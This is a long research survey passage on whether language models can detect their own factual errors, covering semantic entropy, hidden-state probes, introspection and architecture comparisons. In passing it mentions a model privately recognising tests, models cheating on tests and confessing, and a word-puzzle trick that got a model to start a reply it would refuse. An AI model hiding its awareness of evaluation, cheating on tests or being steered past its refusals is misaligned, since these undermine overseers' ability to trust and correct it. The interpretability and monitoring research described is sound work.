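Other researchers argue that the gap reflects poor measurement. They think networks encode whether a statement is true, and that better probes could read this from the hidden states. If so, an AUROC of 0.79 is a limit of current methods, not of the models. Yona and colleagues agree that better probes may reduce the drawbacks of filtering. But they doubt that any single representation of truth covers the vast number of rarely mentioned facts, partly because existing probes often work poorly on kinds of questions they were not trained on.

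A useful filter may not need such a representation. If Kalai's birthday never appeared in the training text, the hidden states could still reveal that the model had little basis for answering "15 June", even though they could not reveal the error by comparing that date with the right one. That would be enough to withhold the answer. A probe that relied on this signal would miss falsehoods that the training text often repeats, because the model would seem to have good support for them. These misses might be rare enough for the probe's AUROC to exceed 0.95, and neither the theorems nor the simulation rules this out. To find out, researchers would need to test probes on rare facts in subjects left out of the probes' training.

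## Do models carry a signal of their own errors?

Training a model to flag its own errors, or adding a component to detect them, can work only if something in the network distinguishes a guessed birthday from a known one. Researchers have looked for such a signal in the model's token probabilities, the agreement among its answers to a repeated question, and its hidden states.

### Token probabilities

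The signal that takes the least computation is the probability the model assigns to its own answer, which is the product of the answer's token probabilities. If a model assigns "15" a probability of 5% and then "June" a probability of 10%, the probability of "15 June" is 0.5%. The product shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers often average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead, or use only the first token's probability.

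These figures mix uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the wording. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France ten times and writes "Paris" five times, "It's Paris" three times and "France's capital Paris" twice. Its most likely wording has a probability of only 50%, although it names the same city every time.

### Agreement between repeated answers

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with this problem by grouping answers by meaning. *HalluScan* (2026) sets out a simple version of the calculation:

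1. A program asks the model the same question K times, typically ten, with random sampling.
2. A language model compares the answers in pairs. If each answer implies the other, both go into the same group. "Paris" and "It's Paris" do, but "15 June" and "some time in June" do not, because only the first implies the second.
3. The share of the K answers that fall into group k is the probability p_k of that meaning.
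4. The semantic entropy is −Σ p_k ln p_k, added up over all the groups. It is zero when every answer means the same thing and ln K when no two do.

The table compares this with the same calculation on exact wordings. The second row adapts an example from Farquhar and colleagues, in which a model is asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib and sometimes names the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one.

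| Ten answers | Entropy of wordings | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Paris, in three wordings (5, 3 and 2 times) | 1.03 | 0 |
| Right protein 6 times, wrong one 4 times, worded alike | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Ten different birthdays | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| The same wrong birthday ten times | 0 | 0 |

The model appears less sure about Paris than about the protein when its answers are compared by wording. Grouping the answers by meaning corrects this order. Neither calculation detects the error in the last row. Farquhar and colleagues designed their method only for errors that change arbitrarily between attempts, which they call confabulations.

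Semantic entropy detected errors with an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of six models, from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, and five sets of questions. Entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning scored 0.69, as did a probe on hidden states. P(True), the model's own probability that its answer is true, scored 0.70. These averages count every kind of error, including the consistent ones that semantic entropy cannot detect, so arbitrary errors must have been a large share of the total.

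The grouping step can also go wrong. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, one model answered "1998" in some attempts and "1 October 1998" in others. The method put these into different groups and flagged a correct answer as a likely confabulation.

To check a longer text, a program first has to split it into separate claims. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people. They split the biographies into 150 claims and generated questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered every question three times. Comparing those answers with the original claim detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true.

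Results on newer models vary with the subject. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026), semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 for Llama 3.2 3B on trivia, 0.74 on biomedical questions and 0.69 on a second medical set, where the model got only 22% of the answers right. A score computed from token probabilities had AUROCs of 0.66, 0.66 and 0.69, so generating many answers gave no better signal than generating one on the hardest questions.

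### Probes on hidden states

A probe avoids the cost of repeated answers. To build one, researchers have a model answer many questions whose answers they know, save the hidden state at the end of each answer, and label it right or wrong. The simplest probe then fits the formula

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

h is the hidden state, w holds one weight for each number in h, and w · h multiplies each number by its weight and adds the results. The constant b shifts the total up or down. Fitting the probe means choosing w and b so that right answers score near 1 and wrong ones near 0. The probe can then score a new answer from its hidden state, which the network computes anyway.

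Probes can also learn to predict disagreement among a model's answers. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trained probes to tell from a single hidden state whether a question's semantic entropy would be high or low. This training requires no answer key. The probes worked even on the hidden state at the end of the question, so at least in the fairly small models of that study, there is some sign of a coming guess before the model writes anything. These probes also predicted errors better than probes trained on correctness when tested on kinds of question the probes hadn't been trained on.

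Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025), in *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, built a much more elaborate reader called Gnosis, a network of about 5 million parameters attached to a model whose own weights stay frozen. Gnosis takes in the final layer's hidden states for the whole question and answer, and the attention maps, which record how much each token drew on every earlier one. It shrinks both to a fixed size, so a long answer takes no more computation to check than a short one. One small encoder summarises the hidden states, another summarises the attention maps, and a final stage uses both summaries to estimate the probability that the answer is right.

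For training, each model answered about 14,000 maths problems twice and 40,000 trivia questions once, and a program checked its responses against the known answers. For the largest model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, the whole process took about 12 hours on two graphics processors and cost $25.

The researchers compared Gnosis with outside judges, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table gives the AUROC for two of the models they tested.

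| Questions | Model answering | Gnosis | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | Qwen3 4B-Instruct | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Competition maths | gpt-oss-20B | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Trivia | Qwen3 4B-Instruct | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Trivia | gpt-oss-20B | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Academic subjects | Qwen3 4B-Instruct | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Academic subjects | gpt-oss-20B | 0.75 | 0.78 |

Gnosis also beat a judge with 8 billion parameters on all three kinds of question when the smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, was answering, scoring 0.95 against 0.90 on maths, 0.87 against 0.84 on trivia and 0.80 against 0.76 on academic subjects. Ghasemabadi and Niu's claim that Gnosis "consistently" outperforms large judges is too strong, because Gemini did better in two of the six rows above and on Qwen3 1.7B's trivia answers, where it scored 0.90. Gnosis also had an advantage, because it had trained on maths and trivia answers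 from the model it was judging. But it has no store of facts to check answers against, so most of what it uses must come from the model's own activity.

It is less clear whether that activity reveals errors or only the difficulty of the problem. The maths score pools problems from several competitions, some much harder than others, so a component that only detected hard problems would do fairly well. A Gnosis trained on Qwen3 1.7B scored 0.93 on the maths answers of Qwen3 4B-Thinking, close to the 0.96 of one trained on that model. Ghasemabadi and Niu conclude that errors leave similar traces in models of different sizes. Gnosis was also nearly as accurate after processing 40% of an answer as after processing all of it. Difficulty could explain both results, since it would also look similar across sizes and would show early. Kadavath and colleagues had already found that P(IK), a model's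 learned estimate of whether it can answer a question, mostly reflected general difficulty.

The trivia scores range from 0.83 to 0.89, and the highest is above the 0.70 to 0.85 range that Yona and colleagues found in the literature. But they class this trivia set as common knowledge, so the scores are weak evidence about rarely mentioned facts such as a stranger's birthday.

Whether Gnosis counts as an architectural change depends on whether it counts as part of the network. It adds a new part with its own weights, so the combined system has a new design. But the original model keeps its parts and weights and writes the same tokens as before, because Gnosis doesn't feed its score back into the generation loop. LeCun objects to that loop, so Gnosis is hard to call the redesign he has in mind. Its results favour the training view on one point, since they suggest that a standard transformer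 already computes much of what a filter needs, though whether the model itself can use that information is a separate question.

### Where the signal fails

Probes often do worse on questions unlike those they were trained on. Farquhar and colleagues found this when they trained their probe on one set of questions and tested it on another. Similarly, Gnosis transfers poorly between models that write out long reasoning and models that answer directly. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) cites two 2025 studies with differing results. Haller and co-authors found that true and false statements became harder to separate as the test material became less familiar, but Bao and co-authors found that some probes carried over to logically transformed statements and to new question-answering tasks.

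A model can also assign high certainty to a wrong answer on a question it can answer correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model repeatedly answered correctly, then added a short introduction before each one. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, which contains deliberate spelling mistakes, a student called Bob is trying his best to pass a test. The model then got some of the questions wrong, and the researchers measured its certainty in those answers using the first token's probability, the gap between that probability and the second most likely token's, and semantic entropy.

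Even with the cutoff that best separated right answers from wrong ones, each measure of certainty classed between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers as certain. Post-training seemed to make this worse. About 20% of Mistral-7B's errors had a first-token probability above 0.5, while about 20% of its instruction-tuned version's errors had one of 0.9 or higher. A model with 27 billion parameters did no better than one with 9 billion.

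These confident errors recurred on the same questions more often than chance would predict. Of the trivia questions on which Llama-3.1-8B made a confident error after at least one of the two introductions, it made one after both on 27%. Random sets of its errors of the same size overlapped by less than 4%.

The introductions were meant to provoke errors, so the percentages do not show how common such errors are in ordinary use. Yona and colleagues cite confident errors as a sign that the information needed to spot them is often missing even from the hidden states. The experiment only weakly supports this, because all three measures of certainty come from the model's output probabilities or its repeated answers. A probe might still find signs of error that these measures miss. In these cases the model did have the right answer, which could conflict with the wrong one.

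### The model's verdict or the truth

Even a probe that predicts correctness well may be reading something else. Suppose a model works out 14 × 14, gets 197, and says that it believes its answer is correct. The right answer is 196. Lu uses this example to separate two things that usually go together, whether an answer is right and whether the model would endorse it:

| | Model endorses the answer | Model rejects the answer |
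|---|---|---|
| **Answer is right** | 196, "correct" | 196, "incorrect" |
| **Answer is wrong** | 197, "correct" | 197, "incorrect" |

Most answers fall in the top left or bottom right, where a probe for truth and a probe for the model's verdict would give the same results. If a model endorses 85% of its right answers and 15% of its wrong ones, a probe that read only this verdict would have an AUROC of 0.85, at the top of the usual range, and would look like a good detector of truth. But it would pass every wrong answer that the model endorsed, and those are the confident errors a filter most needs to stop.

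The other two boxes can tell the probes apart. A probe for truth should give the rejected 196 a higher score than the endorsed 197, and a probe for the verdict should do the opposite. Lu tested this as follows:

1. Four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered maths problems and questions about film actors, eight times each.
2. For questions with both right and wrong answers, Lu kept one of each and saved the hidden state at the last token of the answer.
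3. In a separate step, the model said whether the answer was correct. Lu kept only cases where it gave one of the two replies a probability of at least 70%.
4. Lu subtracted the average hidden state of the wrong answers from that of the right ones. The result is a direction, and an answer scores higher the further its hidden state lies along it.
5. Lu fitted the direction on maths and tested it on films, and then the other way round, using only answers where the verdict and the truth disagreed.

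In all eight tests (four models, with two directions of transfer each), the probe tended to rank wrong answers the model endorsed above right answers the model rejected. It put the right answer first in only 13% to 43% of pairs, even though it was trained only on labels for correctness.

Lu then tried to isolate the two signals. Write A for the average hidden state of right answers that the model endorsed, B for right but rejected, C for wrong but endorsed and D for wrong and rejected. The two directions are

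truth = [(A − C) + (B − D)] / 2

verdict = [(A − B) + (C − D)] / 2

The truth direction and the verdict direction each come from comparing answers that differ either in truth or in the model's verdict, with the other held fixed. Across subjects, the verdict direction predicted the model's verdict with an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.93. The truth direction predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.17 to 0.44, worse than guessing. Because truth and verdict are opposites in all these test cases, a score below 0.5 means that even the direction built to track truth followed the verdict. The gap between the two directions remained when Lu controlled for the length and probability of the answers, so the verdict reflects more than token probability.

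Hidden states may still contain information about truth, because Lu tested only simple directions of this kind, on fairly small models and on cases picked because the model was sure of its verdict. A nonlinear reader such as Gnosis might do better, but we can't tell from its AUROC on ordinary answers, because truth and the model's verdict mostly agree on them. For one model, Llama-3.1-8B, the truth direction worked within maths and failed only when applied to another subject.

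A probe for the verdict could still help by flagging doubtful answers without having to ask the model about each one. But it would add little to the information the model already gives when asked.

### Turning internal activity into text

A probe returns one number for a property that researchers chose in advance. Newer tools produce a description, which might show what a signal is about. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, describes training two copies of a model together. The first turns a set of the model's internal numbers into text, and the second tries to rebuild the numbers from the text alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the text has to carry information about the model's internal state. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release,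 these descriptions indicated that the model sometimes took a situation to be a test without saying so. The researchers used other methods to check such findings.

This training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true. A description can help the second copy rebuild the numbers and still include invented details, and the tool that writes it is itself a language model. A description such as "the model is guessing the date" would therefore need the same checking as a probe's score. A related tool, which reads out concepts from a network's middle layers, has a similar fault. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present preliminary results from an improved version that still has to filter out spurious words.

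Anthropic nevertheless sees a growing need for monitors that read a model's internal activity. In December, Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team had moved from trying to understand networks completely to safety work with nearer-term benefits. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so their output may reveal less. Lindsey writes that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy such monitors. The team's monitoring work focuses on unwanted behaviour that a model does not put into words, so it may not carry over to honest mistakes such as an invented birthday.

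### Truth or familiarity

Lu suggests that the model's verdict may draw on how familiar or fluent an answer is, as well as on evidence for it. Lu also cites Cheang and co-authors (2026), who argue that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has stored, and that some false answers look the same inside the network as successful recall.

An experiment could separate truth from familiarity in the way Lu separated truth from the verdict. Researchers could add invented people to a model's training text, so they would know exactly how often each birthday appeared. For some of these people, hundreds of web pages would repeat the same wrong date, copied from one another, while a few reliable biographies gave the right one. The biographies are needed because if every document gave the wrong date, neither a person nor a model could tell from the documents that it was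 wrong. The researchers would then train a probe on a different topic and use it to score both dates for each person.

The signal would track truth if the probe usually ranked the correct but rarely mentioned date above the wrong but often repeated one, even when the model's own judgement favoured the wrong date. If the probe usually ranked the repeated date higher, the signal would track familiarity, and a filter built on it would miss widely copied mistakes.

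## Can models read that signal and act on it?

A probe can often detect from a network's hidden states that an answer is doubtful, but the probe is separate from the network and doesn't affect what it writes. For a model to filter its own answers, its later computation has to use that information, so that when it would be guessing a date, it is more likely to write "I don't know" than "15 June". A probe may pick up a pattern that the network itself doesn't use. Researchers can test whether the network uses a pattern by changing it and seeing whether the answer changes.

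### A refusal that familiar names switch off

In 2025 a team at Anthropic did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model of the time. They worked with features, which are patterns of internal activity that each tend to accompany one idea. Asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, Haiku answered basketball. Asked the same about Michael Batkin, a name it did not know, it apologised and declined. The team traced the difference to a simple mechanism:

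1. Any question in the chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, which push the model towards an apology. Declining is therefore the default.
2. An unfamiliar name strengthens these features.
3. A familiar name activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" ones, and the model answers.

When the team strengthened the "known answer" features in the Batkin question, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they weakened the same features in the Jordan question, it sometimes replied as if unsure.

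The mechanism can misfire. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous paper that he did not write, though it declined the same question about Josh Batson, who is less well known. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the "known answer" features, and when the team suppressed them, Haiku declined to name a paper by him too. It had apparently answered because his name was familiar rather than because it could recall his papers. DeepSeek-V3's invented birthdays may have the same cause, since Kalai's name appears on many papers, but nobody has traced how the model produced them.

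Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, also found internal directions that indicate whether a model recognises a person or thing as one it can recall facts about. The Haiku circuit is only part of the explanation, though. The team that studied Haiku had to change the features far beyond their normal strength, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Haiku decline the Jordan question.

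Even so, this is a filter inside a standard transformer, and its signal controls the output. Its main weakness is that it measures whether the name is familiar rather than whether the model knows the fact.

### Detecting a planted thought

A model could learn from examples that rare names call for an apology, without monitoring anything about itself. To test for self-monitoring more directly, Jack Lindsey created internal states that nothing in the prompt mentioned. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the procedure, called concept injection:

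1. Lindsey recorded a model's hidden state after a request such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. The remainder is a list of numbers that represents bread.
2. A prompt told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its mind, and asked whether it detected one.
3. On some trials, Lindsey added the numbers for one of 50 concepts to the model's hidden states at a single layer while it replied.
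4. Another model judged the replies. A reply counted as a success only if it reported a thought before mentioning the concept, and then identified the concept correctly.

The order matters because a model that has already written "bread" could work out from its own text that bread is on its mind.

Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best-performing Claude models in the study, succeeded on about 20% of trials when concepts were injected at the most effective layer and strength. Without an injection, none of the publicly released models reported a thought in 100 trials. Lindsey also injected concepts while asking unrelated questions to which the right answer was no. The models did not start answering yes, so the injections were not simply making them more agreeable.

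The ability depends heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, just 2 of 50 replies suggested it had noticed the injection. Models with only pretraining reported injections no more often when there was one than when there was none. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, also found moderate detection with no false alarms, strongest when the model was acting as a post-trained assistant. Post-training therefore seems to bring out this ability, even though it often makes stated confidence less accurate.

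Another of Lindsey's experiments tests something closer to what a filter does. Lindsey forced the model to reply with an irrelevant word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to. Models usually called the word an accident. But when Lindsey injected the concept of bread into the hidden states from before the reply, Opus 4.1 often accepted the word as intentional and made up a reason for it. The model was apparently comparing the word with a record of what it had been about to write.

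This resembles the fast brain signal that follows a slip of the finger. Both can catch only an output that differs from the plan. When a model invents a birthday, the date it writes matches the plan, so this kind of signal misses the error.

### Noticing something odd

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that such results do not yet establish introspection. They set two conditions. A model's report must depend on internal information that nobody could recover from the prompt alone, and the model must represent something about its own states, such as "I produced this answer by guessing". Concept injection meets the first condition by design, but they doubt that it meets the second. In Lindsey's trials, the injection was the only unusual event, so a model that merely detected something odd would have given the same replies.

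They separated the two explanations by adding a "gaslight" condition, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but left its hidden states unchanged. A model that monitors its internal states should not report an injection in this condition. They tested open models because outsiders cannot access the internal states of Lindsey's Claude models.

Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern when they could choose only between "injection" and "no injection", but they also classed gaslight trials as injections. When the researchers added "the prompt was manipulated" as a third option, Llama performed near chance and favoured the injection option, while Qwen mostly chose "no intervention". Singh and colleagues also cite Lederman and Mahowald, who argue that models detect an anomaly but cannot identify its content. When the models guess wrongly,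 they tend to name common, concrete things such as an apple.

A filter might not need to meet the second condition. The human ability to tell seeing from imagining is useful even though it may rest on comparing one total with one threshold. An anomaly detector could serve as a filter if guessing were an anomaly, but it probably isn't. An injected vector disturbs the network in a way that ordinary text does not, whereas a model that guesses an unknown date is doing what pretraining taught it to do. Concept injection is therefore weak evidence that models can notice their own guesses, even if the reports of injected thoughts are genuine.

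### Acting on ordinary doubt

Games that require a model to use its confidence are more relevant, because the model's doubt arises naturally. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025), by Ackerman, uses two. In the Delegate Game, a model either answers a question itself or passes it to a teammate. Ackerman had already recorded whether the model answered the same questions correctly and what probabilities it gave its answers. Most models were more likely to delegate questions they had been less certain about or had answered wrongly, even after Ackerman controlled for superficial features of the questions.

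The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can predict its own answer. The model is told that its earlier answer to a question was wrong, but not what it was, and has to choose a different one. To do this reliably, it has to work out what it would have said. Models did relatively poorly. Ackerman concludes that recent models can detect and act on an internal confidence signal, but that the ability is "quite limited and context-dependent".

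Controls for superficial features matter a lot in such studies, because the wording of a question can reveal more than it seems to. Singh and colleagues showed this using an experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and co-authors, in which a prompt contradicted a fact the model knew, for instance by suggesting that Rome is the capital of France. The model had to predict, using three categories, how strongly its hidden states favoured one of the two answers. Singh and colleagues gave the same task to a simple classifier that received only the names of two things, such as France and Rome, and no information from the model's later processing.

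| Share of categories predicted correctly | The model itself | Classifier that saw only two names |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, strength of the known answer | 46% | 50% |
| Llama 3 70B, strength of the contradicting answer | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 27B, strength of the known answer | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B, strength of the contradicting answer | 42% | 50% |

The classifier did at least as well as the models, so the models' success isn't evidence that they read their own hidden states. Singh and colleagues suspect that simple properties of the names, such as how often they occur in text, revealed the categories. Models in the Delegate Game could have used similar cues if Ackerman's controls missed any.

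### What a model can put into words

Even if a model has a signal of doubt, it may be unable to report it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., Anthropic, 2026) examines which internal patterns Claude can report. For each token in Claude's vocabulary, the researchers found the pattern that, averaged over many texts, makes the model more likely to write that token now or later. The space built from these patterns, which they call the J-space, accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's internal activity at any layer.

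The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it replied, they replaced the internal representation of its choice with that of another item. They split each representation into the part inside the J-space, typically 6% to 7% of the total, and the rest. They then replaced one part at a time, changing each by the same amount. The new item was among the model's five most likely replies in 59% of trials when they replaced the J-space part, but in only 5% when they replaced the rest.

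A model can also use information that it is not ready to report. When a passage called for an adjective next, Sonnet supplied one, but the word "adjective" appeared in its J-space only when researchers asked which part of speech came next. Doubt might likewise shape an answer without being reportable until someone asks about it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that recalling simple facts does not involve the J-space, so a model might produce a birthday, real or invented, without any information about the date's reliability entering the part it can report.

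Some of the J-space's contents look like self-monitoring. The word "ERROR" appears there when Claude reads code containing an error that nobody has pointed out. When the researchers told Sonnet not to think about something while it copied a sentence, "damn" appeared in 82% of trials, compared with 30% for the version with only pretraining. The researchers tentatively call this a trace of metacognition, because the instruction itself might have produced the word. The forbidden idea appeared in nearly every trial, so there were hardly any successes to compare with the failures.

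None of this shows that the J-space encodes a model's confidence in a fact, as the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache point out in a commentary that Anthropic invited, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They recommend testing whether the J-space encodes confidence, errors and the boundary between what the model does and doesn't know.

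### Correcting an answer

A model that can detect an error might still fail to correct it. In 2023 Jie Huang and co-authors reported that language models could rarely improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside feedback. According to *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026), the revised answers were often worse. The paper also cites work in which models failed to correct errors even when told where the errors were, and in which flawed reflection strengthened a false belief.

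A review can lower a model's score even if it corrects wrong answers at a higher rate than it spoils right ones. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and its review corrects 30% of the wrong answers but spoils 10% of the right ones. The model gains 6 right answers and loses 8, so its score falls to 78. To raise the score at 80% accuracy, the review has to correct wrong answers at more than four times the rate at which it spoils right ones. At 95% accuracy, the ratio has to exceed 19, so better models need a much more careful review.

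A confidence signal would help by choosing which answers to review. Suppose it flags 20 of the 100 answers and half of those are wrong. With the same rates of correcting and spoiling, the model gains 3 right answers and loses 1, so its score rises to 82 even though the review itself is no better. This assumes that review works as well on the flagged answers as on the others, which may be optimistic because flagged questions are likely to be harder.

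Newer models can correct some errors. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 do so when they can recheck the steps. Gurnee and co-authors forced Sonnet 4.5 to begin replies with a factual error, such as the wrong capital city, or with a choice that was plainly wrong for the person described. The model corrected itself or ended its reply almost every time, and defended the error in 3% of cases. These results are direct evidence against the assumption in LeCun's formula that a model can never recover from a wrong token.

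But the researchers had chosen those errors, and the model knew the right answers. A model's own factual errors are different because they are statements it found likely. The model also does not always object when its J-space suggests a conflict. When the researchers forced Sonnet to choose an option it had previously rejected on a question of values, the word "BUT" appeared strongly in its J-space, yet Sonnet went on to argue for that option in 88% of cases.

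When a model can change course may also matter. The Anthropic team that studied Haiku's name circuit used a word puzzle to trick the model into starting a reply it would normally refuse to give. Haiku broke off only when it began a new sentence, and it tended to continue for longer when the prompt told it not to use punctuation. This somewhat supports the idea that writing token by token commits a model to its errors, though the commitment here lasted only for a sentence.

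### Training a model to predict its errors

Developers could also train a model to read its own signal. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten fairly small open models to do this and then examined what they had learned. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. The researchers then gave each model a small added output and trained it to predict, before answering, how much probability it would give to the right option. They tested it on topics absent from the training questions.

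Before training, the confidence that the models stated in words had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.73. Part of this rise may come from measuring confidence differently, because the second figure uses the added output instead of the models' words.

The researchers then compared the predictions with a second quantity, consistency. For a question with M options, it is

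consistency = 1 − H / ln M

H is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the options, so consistency runs from 0 when the probabilities are equal to 1 when one option has all the probability. Suppose a model gives one of four options 97% and the others 1% each. Its consistency is 0.88 whether or not the favoured option is right, but its accuracy on that question, as Yax and colleagues define it, is 97% if that option is right and 1% if it is wrong.

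For Qwen3.5-9B, the correlations on new topics were as follows:

| Test questions | Correlation of trained confidence with accuracy | Correlation with consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |

On medical questions, the model had mostly learned to report how strongly it favoured one option. It gave high confidence on many questions that it consistently got wrong, and it never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of chance. On arithmetic, it predicted its accuracy almost perfectly, but the new questions were very similar to the training questions. When the researchers tested models trained on arithmetic with science or medical questions, the models' confidence again followed how consistently they chose the same answer.

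Yax and colleagues interpret these as two kinds of self-knowledge. A model can read how concentrated its own answers are, which works on any subject. It can also learn how often it is right on particular kinds of question, as an outside observer could, but this knowledge applies mainly to questions similar to those in training. Consistency could be read from the middle layers of the network, so the models were not simply copying it from their final output scores.

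This supports the training view up to a point, because a standard network can learn to report a signal that carries over to new subjects. But the signal is nearly the same one researchers already get by asking a model the same question several times, and it misses the same confident errors. The training also left the models unable to answer questions, so each one could only make predictions about the model it had been before. A practical filter would need one model that can do both, or a second copy to do the predicting.

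Joglekar and co-authors at OpenAI trained a model to add a confession after each answer, and rewarded the confession only for honesty. The model learned to confess deliberate violations but not hallucinations, and the same limit may explain why. A model that cheats on a test has usually represented the cheating somewhere in order to do it, but one that firmly holds a false belief may have no representation of the error to report.

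### Separating self-monitoring from learned cues

Most of these results don't show whether a model that declines a question is responding to a gap in its own knowledge or to learned cues about which questions people usually can't answer. A rare name is an obvious cue. Suppose half the people in a test have names that are common in the training text and half have rare names, and the model can correctly give the birthdays of 90% of the people with common names and 10% of those with rare names. A filter based only on how common the name is would predict which birthdays the model can give with an AUROC of 0.90, without using any information about what the model knows.

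An experiment with two copies of a model could separate the explanations. Researchers would train both copies on text about the same invented people, with each name appearing as often in one copy's text as in the other's. Copy A's text would give the birthdays of half the people, and copy B's would give those of the other half. Another fact, such as a home town, would replace each missing birthday. Each half would contain the same mix of common and rare names. The researchers would then train both copies, using other subjects, to decline to answer when they were likely to be wrong, and ask each copy for every birthday.

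Both copies would see the same questions, so if they relied on the wording or the rarity of the name, they would decline to answer about the same people. If they monitored their own knowledge, each would answer about the people whose birthdays it had learned and decline the rest. Kadavath and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2022 with two models trained on different text, and found only a small difference in the expected direction. To check that the stored birthday was controlling the decision, researchers could also weaken that memory in copy A without making the name less familiar, and see whether the copy began to decline.

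A copy could pass just by detecting that no date stood out from the others, which is the consistency signal Yax and colleagues found.

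## Do recurrent, hybrid and probabilistic networks err differently?

Almost all the models in the experiments so far are transformers, so the results can't show whether another design would have a better signal of doubt or make better use of it. Some networks replace part or all of the transformer's attention with recurrence, an older mechanism. Others compute a range of possible values at each step instead of a single one. Researchers have compared both kinds with standard transformers.

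### Looking back or carrying a summary

An attention layer compares the current token with every earlier one, gives each a weight and combines their information in proportion to the weights. To do this, it has to keep data about the whole text. A recurrent layer instead keeps a state of fixed size and updates it with each token. In the simplest case,

h_t = A h_(t−1) + B x_t

Here x_t is the new token, h_t is the updated state, and A and B are learned in training. If the state were a single number and A were 0.9, only 0.5% of a token's contribution would remain after 50 more tokens. Newer designs such as Mamba let the current token affect what enters the state, so they can keep a name and drop filler. Hybrid models combine recurrent layers with attention layers.

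Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Olmo Hybrid* that, for a text of 32,000 tokens, a standard attention layer stores 485 times as much data as their recurrent layer.

If a prompt contains Kalai's birthday, an attention layer can retrieve it from there, while a recurrent layer can use it only if its state has retained it. If the prompt doesn't contain it, both designs depend on what training stored in their weights, so there is no obvious reason for them to differ in how often they invent a birthday.

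### Similar totals, different errors

In *Do Robot Snakes Dream like Electric Sheep?*, Huang, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2024) tested attention-only, recurrent and hybrid models with between 130 million and 70 billion parameters. The 20 tasks covered answering questions from memory, summarising, reading comprehension, following instructions, spotting hallucinations and checking facts. No type of model hallucinated more than the others overall, but results differed greatly on two tasks, PopQA and MemoTrap. PopQA consists of questions about little-known people and things. In MemoTrap, the model must complete a well-known proverb with an unusual ending, and it fails if it gives the memorised one.

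The table compares pairs of models of similar size, with the attention-only model first. It includes TriviaQA, a test of general trivia, for comparison. Higher scores are better.

| Attention-only / recurrent or hybrid | PopQA | TriviaQA | MemoTrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B / FalconMamba-7B | 17.5 / 0.7 | 58.7 / 64.1 | 38.9 / 58.8 |
| Mixtral / Jamba | 31.9 / 0.4 | 79.2 / 58.3 | 36.1 / 69.3 |
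| Gemma-2B / RecurrentGemma-2B | 13.6 / 7.6 | 47.8 / 47.1 | 47.7 / 54.7 |
| Pythia-2.8B / Mamba-2.8B | 6.0 / 11.9 | 27.4 / 36.7 | 51.0 / 47.3 |

Huang and colleagues suggest that attention makes a model work more like a retrieval system, which memorises facts and looks them up. Recurrent models may memorise less and follow the input text more closely. That would explain why they do worse on rare facts and better on altered proverbs.

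The last row of the table doesn't fit this explanation. Mamba did better than Pythia on rare facts and worse on proverbs. The smaller models in these two families showed broadly the same pattern. This is one of the fairer comparisons, because both families trained on about 300 billion tokens. The other pairs differ more in their training data and methods, so their results may have little to do with recurrence. Huang and colleagues think 300 billion tokens may be too few for the expected pattern to appear, which is possible but untested.

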